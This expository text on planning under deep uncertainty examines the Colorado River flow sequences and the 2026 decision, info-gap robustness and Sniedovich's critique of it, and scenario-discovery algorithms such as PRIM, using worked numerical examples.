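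The real calculation uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the statistics. A sequence with a very dry decade usually has a very dry 20-year period too, and ordinary distance would count much of that dryness twice.

This procedure guards against near-copies, such as the seven extra wet futures in the earlier example. But because it selects sequences for being unusual, the number of chosen sequences of a given kind is not evidence of how likely that kind is. It also tends to select errors, because a sequence that is extremely wet due to a fault in a climate model is just as far from the others as one that is that wet for a good reason.

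### The 996 wet sequences

Before choosing from the 5,600 sequences in the CMIP3 group, the agency removed 996 of them, or 18%, to keep out what it called "dubious high flows". A sequence stayed in only if it met all four of these conditions:

- its wettest year was below 26.45 million acre-feet;
- its wettest two years averaged below 26.11 million;
- its wettest five years averaged below 24.61 million;
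- its average from 2027 to 2056 was below 16.47 million.

The limits are the highest values found in the Stress Test, Paleo Drought Resampled and Drying with Variability groups. These groups are an odd standard for judging wetness, since they represent a dry recent period, a severe drought and a drying trend. The limits are still fairly generous, because they allow an average of 16.47 million acre-feet, well above the average since 1906.

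The agency describes no corresponding filter for dry sequences. Its stated reason was to avoid shifting the distribution of the final 400 sequences towards wetter conditions. Because the agency scores plans by counting futures, it had to judge what a reasonable mix looks like, even without assigning probabilities. The lack of a dry filter is also easy to defend when the main danger is drought, because including a dry sequence by mistake makes a plan too cautious, while excluding one by mistake could leave cities short of water.

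The agency also didn't apply the filter to the CMIP5-LOCA group, which supplies most of the wettest years in the final set. The sequences with the highest averages must come from that group, because the limit of 16.47 million excludes them from the other groups. Some goals fail in wet conditions, such as avoiding using the spillway at Glen Canyon Dam, which forms Lake Powell. The tests of those goals therefore depend heavily on one unscreened group of projections.

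### From 400 sequences to a score

Average flows in the finished set range from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. About half of the sequences are drier than the 1988 to 2024 average of 13.0 million, and over a quarter are drier than the average since 2000. About a tenth average less than 11 million. In at least half of the sequences, the driest 2-, 5-, 10- and 20-year periods are all drier than any period of the same length measured since 1906.

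The draft combined each sequence with three sets of starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 futures for every plan, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty). That number slightly overstates the variety of the futures, because they contain only 400 different flow sequences.

Demand for water doesn't vary across these futures. Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026), a group of independent Colorado River experts, objected that the modelling assumed demand in the upstream states 40% to 50% above its recent average. They accepted that the other demand levels the agency examined in a separate appendix did not seem to change the main results for dry years much.

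The agency gives each plan a satisficing score. It defines each goal by a quantity, a threshold, a direction and a frequency. For example, one goal is for Lake Powell's monthly level to stay above 3,500 feet in 100% of months. Below 3,490 feet, water cannot pass through the dam's turbines and has to go through outlet pipes that were not designed to be the only way out for long periods.

The Bureau of Reclamation tells readers to pay more attention to the ranking of the plans than to the percentages, because a percentage can change greatly with the choice of sequences and experts don't agree on which sequences are right.

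Rankings are more stable than percentages, but they can also change. If one plan succeeds in every future where another does, it can never score lower. But if each plan succeeds in some futures where the other fails, their ranking can depend on the mix of futures in the set. Suppose that in a set of 100 futures, plan X fails in the 20 that contain a short, severe drought, and plan Y fails in another 30 that contain a long, mild one. X scores 80% and Y 70%. If we add 30 more futures with short, severe droughts, X drops to 62% and Y rises to 77%.

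### The Colorado River District's objection

The Colorado River District represents water users in western Colorado, where much of the river begins. When the draft came out, Aspen Journalism reported the District's concern that the plans did not accommodate an average flow of 9 to 10 million acre-feet a year, the future the District considered probable. The article presented this as a complaint that the projected flows were too optimistic.

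The bounds of the set go down to about 8 million, so they can't be the problem. The mix of sequences is a more plausible one. Only about 40 of the 400 sequences average less than 11 million, so a plan could fail in every one of those and still score 90%. Somebody who expects 9 to 10 million would learn almost nothing from that score.

However, the agency also reported results separately for different flow conditions, including a "critically dry" category. A reader who shares the District's expectation can look only at that category, so the number of wetter sequences in the set makes no difference to them. Castle and colleagues wanted the agency to focus mainly on the dry and critically dry categories because flows from 2020 to 2025 had averaged only 10.8 million acre-feet. This is a good argument for emphasizing those categories, but it doesn't require new sequences.

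In its formal response, *Draft EIS Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026), the Colorado River District objected mainly to the plans, saying that none of them performed under critically dry flows. Even under the best plan, Maximum Operational Flexibility, Lake Mead would be below 975 feet 45% of the time. The District asked for a plan that would meet the goals at least 90% of the time in these conditions. Castle and colleagues quote the agency's own coordinator, who had admitted much the same at a public meeting: "In critically dry periods, all alternatives have unacceptable performance."

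In a normal year, Arizona, California and Nevada may use 7.5 million acre-feet, and Mexico receives 1.5 million. Evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead take roughly another 1.3 million. That adds up to 10.3 million before the four upstream states use any water. Tributaries below Lees Ferry add some water, but a river averaging 9.5 million cannot support these uses for long without large cuts, however the agency times its releases. Brad Udall, a climate researcher at Colorado State University, told Aspen Journalism that one of the weaker plans would perform much like the two strongest if its maximum cut rose from 2.1 million acre-feet to 3 or 4 million.

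The one real fault the District found in the set was that the draft's starting reservoir levels were too high. By February 2026, only one of the three levels was still within the range of the latest projections. The District argued that averaging results over 20 years hid this problem and asked for an analysis of the first five years.

The District also questioned the assumption in some plans that upstream users would voluntarily save up to 500,000 acre-feet a year. The most they had ever saved in one year under an existing programme was about 64,000. The modelling treats these savings as part of the plan, so they happen in every future where the plan calls for them. The size of the savings is therefore a missing dimension of the uncertainty set, and the District asked the agency to test the plans with smaller savings or none.

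The District benefits from a drier forecast, which strengthens its demand that the downstream states cut their use by 1.5 million acre-feet at all times. Still, the agency's results support the District's complaint about the plans whether or not the District's forecast is right.

### The final statement and the August decision

The Bureau of Reclamation received 18,153 submissions on the draft. *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) still uses 400 flow sequences, and its list of notable changes includes no change to them. But the agency dropped two of the three starting conditions and kept only the one labelled "Dry", which reduced the number of futures from 1,200 to 400. It also put more emphasis on the first decade.

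The agency made the drought test harder by removing the futures with fuller reservoirs, although removing futures can make a test easier in other cases. All 400 futures now start at the same assumed reservoir level, so they all start too high if the reservoirs begin 2027 below it.

The final statement also added a preferred plan. The table compares how well the plans keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, first across the whole set and then in futures that average less than 10 million acre-feet a year from 2027 to 2036.

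| Plan | All futures: share with no month below 3,500 feet, 2027–2039 | Critically dry futures: share of months above 3,500 feet, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 87% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 72% |
| Preferred plan, as modelled | 58% | 62% |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 35% |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 20% |

The two columns measure different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the plans rank in the same order in both. The dispute over the mix therefore doesn't seem to affect the ranking for Lake Powell.

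For Lake Mead, the ranking of plans might depend on which futures are counted. The preferred plan keeps the lake above 975 feet throughout in 72% of all futures, compared with 77% for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 74% for Enhanced Coordination. In critically dry futures, the preferred plan does better than both, keeping the lake above that level in 51% of months, compared with 44% for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 41% for Enhanced Coordination. Part of this reversal may come from the change in measure, because the first set of figures counts whole futures and the second counts months.

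The District did not get the plan it asked for. No plan reaches 90% at Lake Powell in critically dry futures, and the preferred plan does worse there than two of the plans already in the draft. The Bureau of Reclamation defends the preferred plan as a balance between protecting the dams and limiting cuts to water users. A separate search for failure conditions suggests that this plan would let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if flows averaged about 10.1 million acre-feet or less over the decade. The agency considers this reasonably unlikely because the driest ten years on record averaged 11.8 million, though it says 2017 to 2026 will probably set a new record low of about 11.5 million. The District expects flows below the 10.1 million threshold, so the preferred plan fails under its forecast.

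On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department (2026), which oversees the agency, adopted a ten-year framework that runs through 2036, and operating rules for 2027 and 2028. The department had intended to set rules for about 20 years, but the seven states could not agree on any. Under the framework, the agency will normally write new operating rules every two years, within fixed limits it calls sideboards. Annual releases from Lake Powell can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and cuts to the downstream states can reach 3 million. California's river commissioner, Hamby (2026), stressed that the framework does not set specific releases or cuts in advance.

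The initial targets are modest. Schmidt, Castle and colleagues (2026) found in *The Colorado River Water Supply Crisis in a Few Graphs Part 2* that the downstream states' reductions over the past four years, including the 2026 forecast, were already similar to those targets.

Revising the rules every two years makes the plan less dependent on the original set. If flows decline faster than expected, the agency can respond even if it didn't predict the decline, much as London can postpone some decisions about its flood defences. The shorter framework also avoids committing anyone to rules for the 2040s and 2050s, when the drying trend is hardest to estimate. But it doesn't narrow the range of flows the agency has to prepare for in the next few years. Averages over about a decade vary more across the 400 sequences than averages over the whole period, because a short run of extreme years affects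 them more.

The revisions must also stay within the sideboards, which the agency justified with the same 400 futures. The agency tested one representative version of the preferred plan, so the scores in the table apply to that version, not to any rules it writes in 2029 or 2031. If the agency expects Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, the framework calls for consultation about further action. That leaves room for larger cuts, but nobody can test the plan while its response to the worst futures is undecided.

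In its comments, the District had opposed a short-term or phased approach, arguing that it would prolong decision-making in a crisis mindset. Its worry is reasonable, because revising the rules works best when there is enough stored water to last until the new ones take effect. When the department announced its decision, the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

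## Info-gap analysis and sets that grow outward from an estimate

The Bureau of Reclamation had to choose its 400 flow sequences before it could score any plan, and critics could then dispute the mix. With info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, planners can postpone choosing bounds. The planner starts from a best estimate, expands the uncertainty set outward from it, and records how large the set is when the plan first fails.

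### Robustness and opportuneness

Ben-Haim works at the Technion, an Israeli university. An info-gap, according to Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision. The analysis has three parts:

- a family of nested sets U(h) around a best estimate, where *h*, the horizon of uncertainty, measures how far the members may lie from the estimate;
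- a model that predicts the performance f(a, s) of each option *a* if possibility *s* is true;
- a performance requirement, such as a goal *g* that f(a, s) has to reach.

U(0) contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The robustness of an option is the largest horizon at which it still meets the goal throughout the set:

robustness(a) = the largest h for which f(a, s) ≥ g for every s in U(h).

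In this invented example, the best estimate of a river's average flow is 13 million acre-feet a year, and U(*h*) contains every flow within a fraction *h* of that estimate, so U(0.1) runs from 11.7 to 14.3. The goal is to keep a reservoir between its minimum and maximum safe levels. Plan P releases water freely and fails if the flow averages less than 11. Plan R keeps the reservoir nearly full and fails if the flow averages more than 14. P's threshold is 2 million acre-feet from the estimate and R's is 1 million. An info-gap analyst would therefore prefer P, whose robustness is 2/13, or about 0.15, to R, whose robustness is 1/13, or about 0.08.

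Info-gap analysis is close to decision scaling, in which planners map a plan's whole failure region F(a). Info-gap robustness reduces that map to one number, the distance from the estimate to the nearest point of F(a).

The calculation needs no outer bound, because the set stops growing at the first failure. *What is Info-Gap Theory?* describes the family of sets as unbounded, except where a quantity is limited by definition, such as a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, considers this an advantage when nobody can tell where extreme possibilities end and impossible ones begin, as in long-range climate modelling, where scientific disputes may prevent anyone from confidently bounding the errors. Ben-Haim's planner wants to know how wrong the models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable,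 while a planner who uses the worst-case rule wants to know how bad the worst case is.

The answer depends on the goal. Suppose a conventional water treatment plant scores 80 out of 100 if the estimate is right and loses 2 points for every 1% of error. A new type of plant scores 95 but loses 5 points for every 1%.

| Goal | Robustness of the conventional plant | Robustness of the new plant |
|---|---|---|
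| 60 | 10% | 7% |
| 75 | 2.5% | 4% |
| 80 | 0% | 3% |

A city that can accept a score of 60 should build the conventional plant, and a city that needs 75 should build the new one. Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma and concludes that the right option depends on what the decision maker needs. The last row illustrates Ben-Haim's point that the outcome a model predicts usually has no robustness, because the slightest error in the wrong direction is enough to miss it.

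The companion measure is opportuneness, which concerns pleasant surprises. If *w* is a windfall, meaning a result much better than the planner expects, then

opportuneness(a) = the smallest h for which f(a, s) ≥ w for at least one s in U(h).

A lower opportuneness value is better. If plan R would leave spare water to sell once the flow reached 13.5, and plan P only once it reached 16, then R's opportuneness is 0.5/13, or about 0.04, and P's is 3/13, or about 0.23. R is therefore more opportune, though P is more robust. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options, or giving up a little robustness where that makes a windfall much easier to reach. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, dismisses the measure as a rule of assuming the best when uncertain. That criticism seems fair if opportuneness decides the choice, since one favorable value in the set is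 enough to satisfy it, but less fair if it only breaks ties.

### Moving the estimate

Suppose new measurements lower the estimated flow from 13 to 12 million acre-feet. The plans have not changed, but P is now 1 million acre-feet from its nearest failure and R is 2 million away. P's robustness falls to 1/12 and R's rises to 2/12, so the analyst would now prefer R.

Plan T fails when the flow is at least 12.5 but below 12.9. It makes emergency cuts in deliveries only when the flow is below 12.5, but it needs a flow of at least 12.9 to deliver in full without letting the reservoir fall too low. The table compares the three plans and adds the share of flows from 8 to 20 in which each succeeds.

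| Plan | Fails when the flow is | Robustness, estimate 13 | Robustness, estimate 12 | Success from 8 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | below 11 | 0.154 | 0.083 | 75% |
| R | above 14 | 0.077 | 0.167 | 50% |
| T | between 12.5 and 12.9 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 97% |

T has the lowest robustness with either estimate, although it succeeds in nearly the whole range, because the set around 13 reaches T's small failure region almost immediately and the analyst stops there. Info-gap robustness is local, meaning it describes performance around one point, while a global measure such as the satisficing score describes performance across the whole uncertainty set. The global measure needs the bounds that info-gap analysis avoids, and its result depends on them. If the range were 12 to 14 instead of 8 to 20, T would succeed in only 80% of it, and P and R in all of it.

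### Sniedovich's critique

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began a campaign against info-gap analysis in Australia at the end of 2006. The tone is fierce. Sniedovich calls the method "voodoo decision theory", and Ben-Haim calls Sniedovich's discussion tendentious. The argument itself is fairly simple. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, and Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, set it out roughly as follows:

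1. Info-gap robustness is a stability radius, a measure that engineers and mathematicians had used for decades.
2. It is also a case of Wald's maximin, the worst-case rule, and not a new kind of decision theory.
3. It is local, because it measures performance only around the estimate.
4. Its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate is poor, the space of possibilities is vast and nothing indicates which values are more likely.
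5. In those conditions, there is no reason to expect the truth to lie near the estimate.
6. The measure is therefore unsuitable for the problems its supporters recommend it for.

A stability radius is the distance from a system's normal setting to the nearest setting at which it becomes unstable. Sniedovich quotes uses of the term from as early as 1957. Replacing "stable" with "good enough" gives the info-gap definition of robustness. Usage varies between fields, and *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) defines the stability radius as how far an uncertain quantity can move while a chosen solution stays optimal or almost optimal. That definition requires comparing the solution with every other option, whereas info-gap robustness uses a fixed goal. The geometry is the same in both, and whether the idea is new doesn't affect whether it works.

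The connection with maximin takes a few lines to prove. In the proof, the planner chooses *h* along with the option, and the payoff is *h* if the option meets its goal under *s* and 0 otherwise.

1. If the option meets its goal throughout U(h), the lowest payoff over that set is *h*.
2. If it fails anywhere in U(h), the lowest payoff is 0.
3. Choosing the *h* with the highest lowest payoff therefore gives the largest *h* at which the option never fails, which is its robustness.

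*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) cites earlier work on this equivalence and proves a similar result for Γ-minimax, a worst-case rule for sets of probability distributions. Under mild conditions, info-gap analysis and Γ-minimax give the same solution at each horizon.

Supporters of info-gap analysis disagree about how much of this to accept. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* presents the method as different in practice from a worst-case strategy, because the planner doesn't have to know the worst case. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 33* (2011), describe it as a generalisation of maximin that finds the worst outcome at each horizon. Both descriptions are compatible with the proof. The mathematics is maximin, but a planner who can't name a final set still learns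 from how the guarantee weakens as the set grows.

Ben-Haim denies that the method is local. He argues that if the models can be enormously wrong without making the outcome unacceptable, then confidence is warranted over a wide domain, and the analyst has to judge whether the robustness is large enough. This works if the plan's outcome is still acceptable when U(h) has grown to cover everything that could plausibly happen. But to check that, the analyst needs some idea of what could plausibly happen, which is the outer bound the method was supposed to do without.

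Plan P, for example, has a robustness of 15%, but the Colorado's average flow from 2020 to 2025 was 17% below its average from 1988 to 2024. A planner who had used the longer average as the estimate would have seen P fail within a few years, and the robustness calculation could not have shown beforehand that 15% was too little.

The measure would also be more useful if the truth were likely to lie near the estimate, and some users have added this assumption. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 29* (Sniedovich, 2011) quotes two papers co-authored by Jim Hall. One assumes that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, and the other that they cluster around it to some extent. Sniedovich objects that neither assumption is part of Ben-Haim's theory, which is meant for cases where nobody has such information.

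The assumption is often reasonable, but it doesn't fully fix the ranking. Suppose the flow follows a bell curve centred on 13, with a standard deviation of 2. P then fails with a probability of 16%, R with 31% and T with 8%. P and R keep their order, but T, the least robust plan, is still the safest. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the probabilities are close to zero for P, 2% for R and 26% for T, which matches the info-gap ranking. So the measure is more trustworthy when the estimate is good, even though its supporters recommend it for cases where the estimate is bad.

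Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. In the simplest case, only the outcome of keeping things as they are is certain. Staying put is then sure to succeed if the present situation meets the goal, and if it doesn't, changing can't be worse because staying put is sure to fail. As evidence, Ben-Haim points to info-gap strategies in animal foraging and financial markets, where competition should weed out those who choose badly. He accepts that the rule has exceptions.

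The rule certainly holds when one plan's failures include all of another's. If plan Q fails only below 10, it succeeds wherever P does, so it is at least as likely to succeed as P under any probability distribution. But we can see this by comparing the two failure regions, without an estimate. Where the regions don't overlap, as with P and R, which plan is more likely to succeed depends on probabilities that the robustness measure leaves out.

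Mark Burgman, an ecologist who has used the method, offered a more modest defence, reproduced in Sniedovich (2008), *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*. Burgman argues that people eventually have to buy a nature reserve or build a fence, and however they reached that decision, they then want to know how far reality can depart from the model behind it before the project disappoints them. Sniedovich replies that ecologists don't use the method this way, and quotes papers, including some of Burgman's own, that recommend it for finding robust decisions under severe uncertainty. Sniedovich seems to be right about the papers, but Burgman's question is still reasonable, and a stability radius answers it.

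In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich sums up the critique as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a wild guess cannot produce a reliable decision. This goes slightly too far, because the distance from a wild guess to the nearest failure may be accurate. The mistake is to treat that distance as a measure of safety when there is no reason to trust the guess. The replies therefore do not refute the claims about stability radius, maximin and locality. The measure is unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is wide, but this objection weakens as the estimate improves.

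### Comparisons in climate and water planning

These objections would matter less if info-gap analysis led planners to the same decisions as global methods. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied info-gap analysis and RDM, a global method, to a choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. The model allowed for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation if carbon dioxide passed an uncertain threshold. The two methods produced "similar but not identical policy recommendations".

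According to Sniedovich's review of the manuscript, the study compared four strategies in 2,662 futures. That makes 10,648 combinations, few enough for a computer to score them all, so Sniedovich saw no reason to use a local measure. This objection is strong if the study aimed to find the best strategy, but weaker if it was designed to compare two methods, because it then had to run both. Sniedovich also complained that nobody could check the results, because the manuscript didn't specify the function that scored the strategies.

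In water planning, Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) compared the same two methods and found that the methods selected different strategies. They also identified a practical problem with how the sets grow. If an analyst increases every uncertainty in proportion, the first step might combine 10% less supply with 10% more demand, and the next step 20% less with 20% more. The analyst then never tests 20% less supply with unchanged demand.

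Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, tried to avoid this problem in a study of Sussex North, a water-stressed part of south-east England. They combined 72 supply scenarios with 4 demand scenarios to produce 288 futures, each covering 50 years. They measured the risk of a shortage by multiplying the share of days with a deficit by the total volume of the deficits. A strategy was acceptable in a future if this risk was no higher than over the previous 50 years, which had 20 deficit days and a total deficit of 388 million litres.

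For the info-gap analysis, Roach and colleagues ranked the supply and demand scenarios by severity and started from the median of each. They moved outward to neighbouring scenarios for as long as the strategy succeeded. A strategy's robustness was the share of the 288 futures in which it succeeded before every route outward ended in failure. They scored 28,000 randomly generated strategies this way. They compared this with robust optimisation, in which an algorithm evolved strategies over 500 generations and scored each by the share of all 288 futures in which it succeeded.

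At every level of robustness, the info-gap strategies cost more than those from robust optimisation. Spending more than £60 million raised info-gap robustness from zero to only 2%, because several difficult futures lay very close to the starting point. The most robust info-gap strategies regularly included a large new reservoir early on, with a capital cost of £47.8 million. Robust optimisation tended to start with a £36.7 million scheme to reuse treated waste water and add smaller sources later.

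Roach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what they call blocking. A strategy may fail in one future because the drought comes before new supplies are ready, yet succeed in another that ranks as more severe overall. An info-gap search that stops at the first future never reaches the second, so that success doesn't count toward the strategy's robustness. Plan T has the same problem because the search stops at its narrow failure region and never reaches all the lower flows in which it succeeds.

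Part of the cost difference follows from the definitions. The futures that a strategy passes in an outward search are among the futures in which it succeeds, so its info-gap score can never exceed its global score. The cheapest strategy that reaches 60% by the info-gap count therefore can't cost less than the cheapest one that reaches 60% by the global count. Because the info-gap test is stricter, the higher costs aren't evidence that its strategies are poor value.

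Roach and colleagues also tested Sniedovich's concern about the estimate. They started from the median, a mild point and a severe point, the last two in the lower and upper quartiles of severity. The choice of starting point made little difference to the best strategies, especially the more robust ones, because a large enough region of success contains all three points. Below 50% robustness, the mild starting point made cheaper strategies easier to find. These results are reassuring about highly robust strategies, but all three points lay inside the same 288 futures, so the test doesn't show what happens if the truth lies outside them. Roach and colleagues suggest repeating the test on more complex systems.

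### Four concerns from ecology

Ecologists have used info-gap analysis to make decisions about reserves, endangered species and invasive pests. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, reviewed these uses and advised ecologists not to use the method by default. They were concerned about its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local nature, arbitrary choices in the model of error, and the way users bring in ideas of plausibility as they go along.

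Arbitrary choices in the model of error can reverse a ranking even if the estimate stays the same. In the example with P and R, the set grew equally in both directions. Suppose the analyst instead expects larger errors on the dry side and lets each unit of *h* extend the set by 2 million acre-feet downward but only 0.5 million upward. P then has a robustness of 1 and R has a robustness of 2, so R ranks first with the estimate still at 13. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, an info-gap study of medical tests, treats the unit of error as a judgement that depends on context and gives only a rough calibration. That is enough when plans differ widely in robustness, but in this example the ranking depends on how the analyst scales the errors.

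When several quantities are uncertain, the analyst also has to decide how to weigh them against each other. On the map of Boston's reservoirs, the distance from today's climate to the failure line depends on how many percentage points of rainfall count as equal to one degree of warming, though the position of the line does not.

Some users of info-gap analysis rule out any information about likelihood, then call a large robustness reassuring because larger errors seem implausible. Hayes and colleagues consider this incompatible with the theory's core premise. It would be more consistent to state the plausible range, give reasons for it and accept that the analysis has an outer bound.

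Hayes and colleagues also found that ecological studies dealt almost exclusively with uncertainty about parameters, the numbers in a model. The studies typically left out uncertainty about the model's structure and about how the parameters depend on one another, which can be just as severe. This is the missing-dimension problem again, and enlarging the sets doesn't fix it.

### Reading the distance to the nearest failure

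An info-gap result gives the distance from a stated estimate to the nearest failure, in units the analyst chose. Readers can only use it if the report also gives the estimate, the units, the goal and the failure that ended the search. A hydrologist can learn little from "robustness 0.15", but can dispute the claim that a plan fails if the average flow is below 11, against an estimate of 13.

If the estimate moves by δ, a plan's distance to the nearest failure changes by at most δ, so two plans whose distances differ by more than 2δ keep their order. P and R are 2 million and 1 million acre-feet from failure, so their order holds as long as the estimate moves by less than half a million acre-feet. At an estimate of 12.5 million, the two plans are equally far from failure, and below that R is farther. An analyst can report this tipping point and let readers decide whether they trust the estimate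 to be that accurate.

Info-gap analysis can apply to objectives as well as to physical quantities like river flow. *What is Info-Gap Theory?* mentions uncertainty about the shape of a utility function, so a developer could start from a best-guess reward function and measure the distance to the nearest one under which a policy becomes unacceptable.

Knowing where the nearest failure lies can also help planners improve a plan. T's failure at 12.9 is a poor reason to choose P over T, but it does show that T starts making cuts at a lower flow than it needs to deliver in full. If the planner starts the cuts at 12.9 instead of 12.5, T no longer fails anywhere between 8 and 20.

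## Scenario discovery and the description of failures

An info-gap analyst looks for a plan's nearest failure. In scenario discovery, an analyst collects all of a plan's failures in a set of futures and looks for a short description of them, such as "the plan fails if flow is low and demand is high". Planners who use RDM often find a plan's weaknesses this way, and AI designers could run the same search on candidate objectives.

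Scenario discovery reverses the usual order of scenario planning, in which people imagine a few futures and then work out what each would mean for a plan. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) explains that analysts first simulate the plan in a large number of futures, then write scenarios from the results.

### Peeling a box around the failures

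The most common search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Friedman and Fisher published it in 1999 as a way to find regions of a data set where some quantity is unusually high. Researchers at RAND adapted it to policy analysis, and Bryant and Lempert described its use in a 2010 paper. It works like this:

1. Label each future 1 if the plan fails in it and 0 if the plan succeeds.
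2. Draw a box around all the futures. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each uncertain quantity.
3. At each of these limits, consider cutting off a thin slice that contains a small fraction α of the futures in the box. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box holds only a minimum fraction β of all the futures.
5. Try adding thin slices back, and keep any that raises the share of failures. This step is called pasting.
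6. Look back over the whole series of boxes and choose one.

The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little harm. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) formally states that a fraction (1 − α)^L of the futures remains after *L* cuts. If α and β are both 5%, as in the tests by ter Horst and colleagues, the method can make about 58 cuts.

Analysts judge a box by three criteria:

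coverage = failures inside the box, divided by all failures in the set.
density = failures inside the box, divided by all futures inside the box.

The third criterion, interpretability, has no agreed formula. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) treats it as decreasing with the number of boxes and the number of restricted quantities.

In this invented example, a planner tests a plan in 20 futures, which combine five river flows with four levels of demand, both in millions of acre-feet a year.

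| Demand | Flow 10 | Flow 11 | Flow 12 | Flow 13 | Flow 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4.5 | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 5.0 | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 5.5 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The plan fails in 8 of the 20 futures. With so few futures, each slice has to be a whole row or column.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
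|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 8 | 40% | 100% |
| Flow 13 or less | 16 | 8 | 50% | 100% |
| Flow 12 or less | 12 | 8 | 67% | 100% |
| Flow 11 or less | 8 | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| Flow 11 or less and demand 4.5 or more | 6 | 6 | 100% | 75% |

The first two cuts remove only successes. After that, each increase in density reduces coverage. Which box is best depends on its purpose. A planner who wants an early warning might choose "flow 12 or less", which catches every failure but includes four false alarms. The last box is better for showing that certain conditions reliably make the plan fail, though it misses two failures.

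### When the boundary is diagonal

No single box fits this example perfectly, because the flow the plan needs rises with demand. The planner could instead combine the two quantities. The condition "flow minus demand is less than 7" describes all eight failures and no successes. This amounts to rotating the axes so that a diagonal boundary becomes a cutoff on one axis.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments on how people respond to such descriptions, reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. Users preferred the accuracy and simplicity that rotation made possible, but mainly when the combined quantities were similar in kind. Flow and demand are both volumes of water, so a water manager can interpret their difference. An index that mixed flow with interest rates might predict failures just as well and still be hard to use. The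 experiments measured users' preferences, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they made better decisions.

Other algorithms can follow a complicated boundary more closely. Classification and regression trees (CART) split the futures repeatedly, which can produce many boxes. HHCART(D), a variant, can also make diagonal splits. Ter Horst and colleagues compared both with PRIM on two artificial data sets of 10,000 points with slightly blurred boundaries. The failures formed a tilted rectangle in one and a barbell in the other.

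| Shape | PRIM | CART | HHCART(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | 1 region, coverage 79%, density 80% | 3 regions, 70%, 86% | 2 regions, 80%, 84% |
| Barbell | 2 regions, 68%, 93% | 4 regions, 77%, 90% | 1 region, 88%, 79% |

They concluded that PRIM is still the preferred algorithm, because the others added little accuracy and were harder to interpret. For example, HHCART(D)'s single region for the barbell takes four inequalities to describe, each of which combines both quantities. Two simple shapes are a narrow test, but they should have favoured an algorithm that can cut diagonally.

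A more flexible method may also fit chance patterns in the sample. *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the Colorado River, compares logistic regression, which fits a simple formula for the probability of failure, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On the futures used to fit them, the forest classified 100% correctly and the regression 78%. On new futures, the forest scored 72% and the regression 73%. Bonham deliberately used a linear model for this example, which suits the regression, so the result shows only that extra flexibility doesn't always help. Analysts can check whether it helps by holding back some futures for testing.

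### A ten-year drought below 11.9 million acre-feet

In its draft statement on the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation used PRIM in its simplest form. It described each future by 15 streamflow statistics, similar to those it had used to select the sequences. It then searched one statistic at a time to keep the results easy to interpret, so each "box" was a cutoff on a single statistic.

The agency chose the cutoffs in two steps. For each plan and each statistic, it looked for the value at which about 90% of the futures predicted to succeed did succeed. Then it picked the statistic that best predicted failure, on average across the plans. Using the same statistic for every plan makes the plans easy to compare, but that statistic may not be the best predictor for each plan.

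The agency used the average flow over the driest ten-year period to describe when a plan would fail to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. It found that the Supply Driven plan would probably fail if that average was below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The driest ten years on record at the time, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The agency concluded that the plan can reasonably be expected to fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

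The condition is easier to meet than it may sound, because only one of the 25 overlapping ten-year periods in each 34-year simulation has to be that dry.

The agency considers the finding powerful because it does not depend on any single group of streamflow sequences correctly describing the future. Unlike a satisficing score, the cutoff can be used by both someone who expects a drought of 11 million acre-feet and someone who expects nothing below 13 million, without either having to accept the other's forecast.

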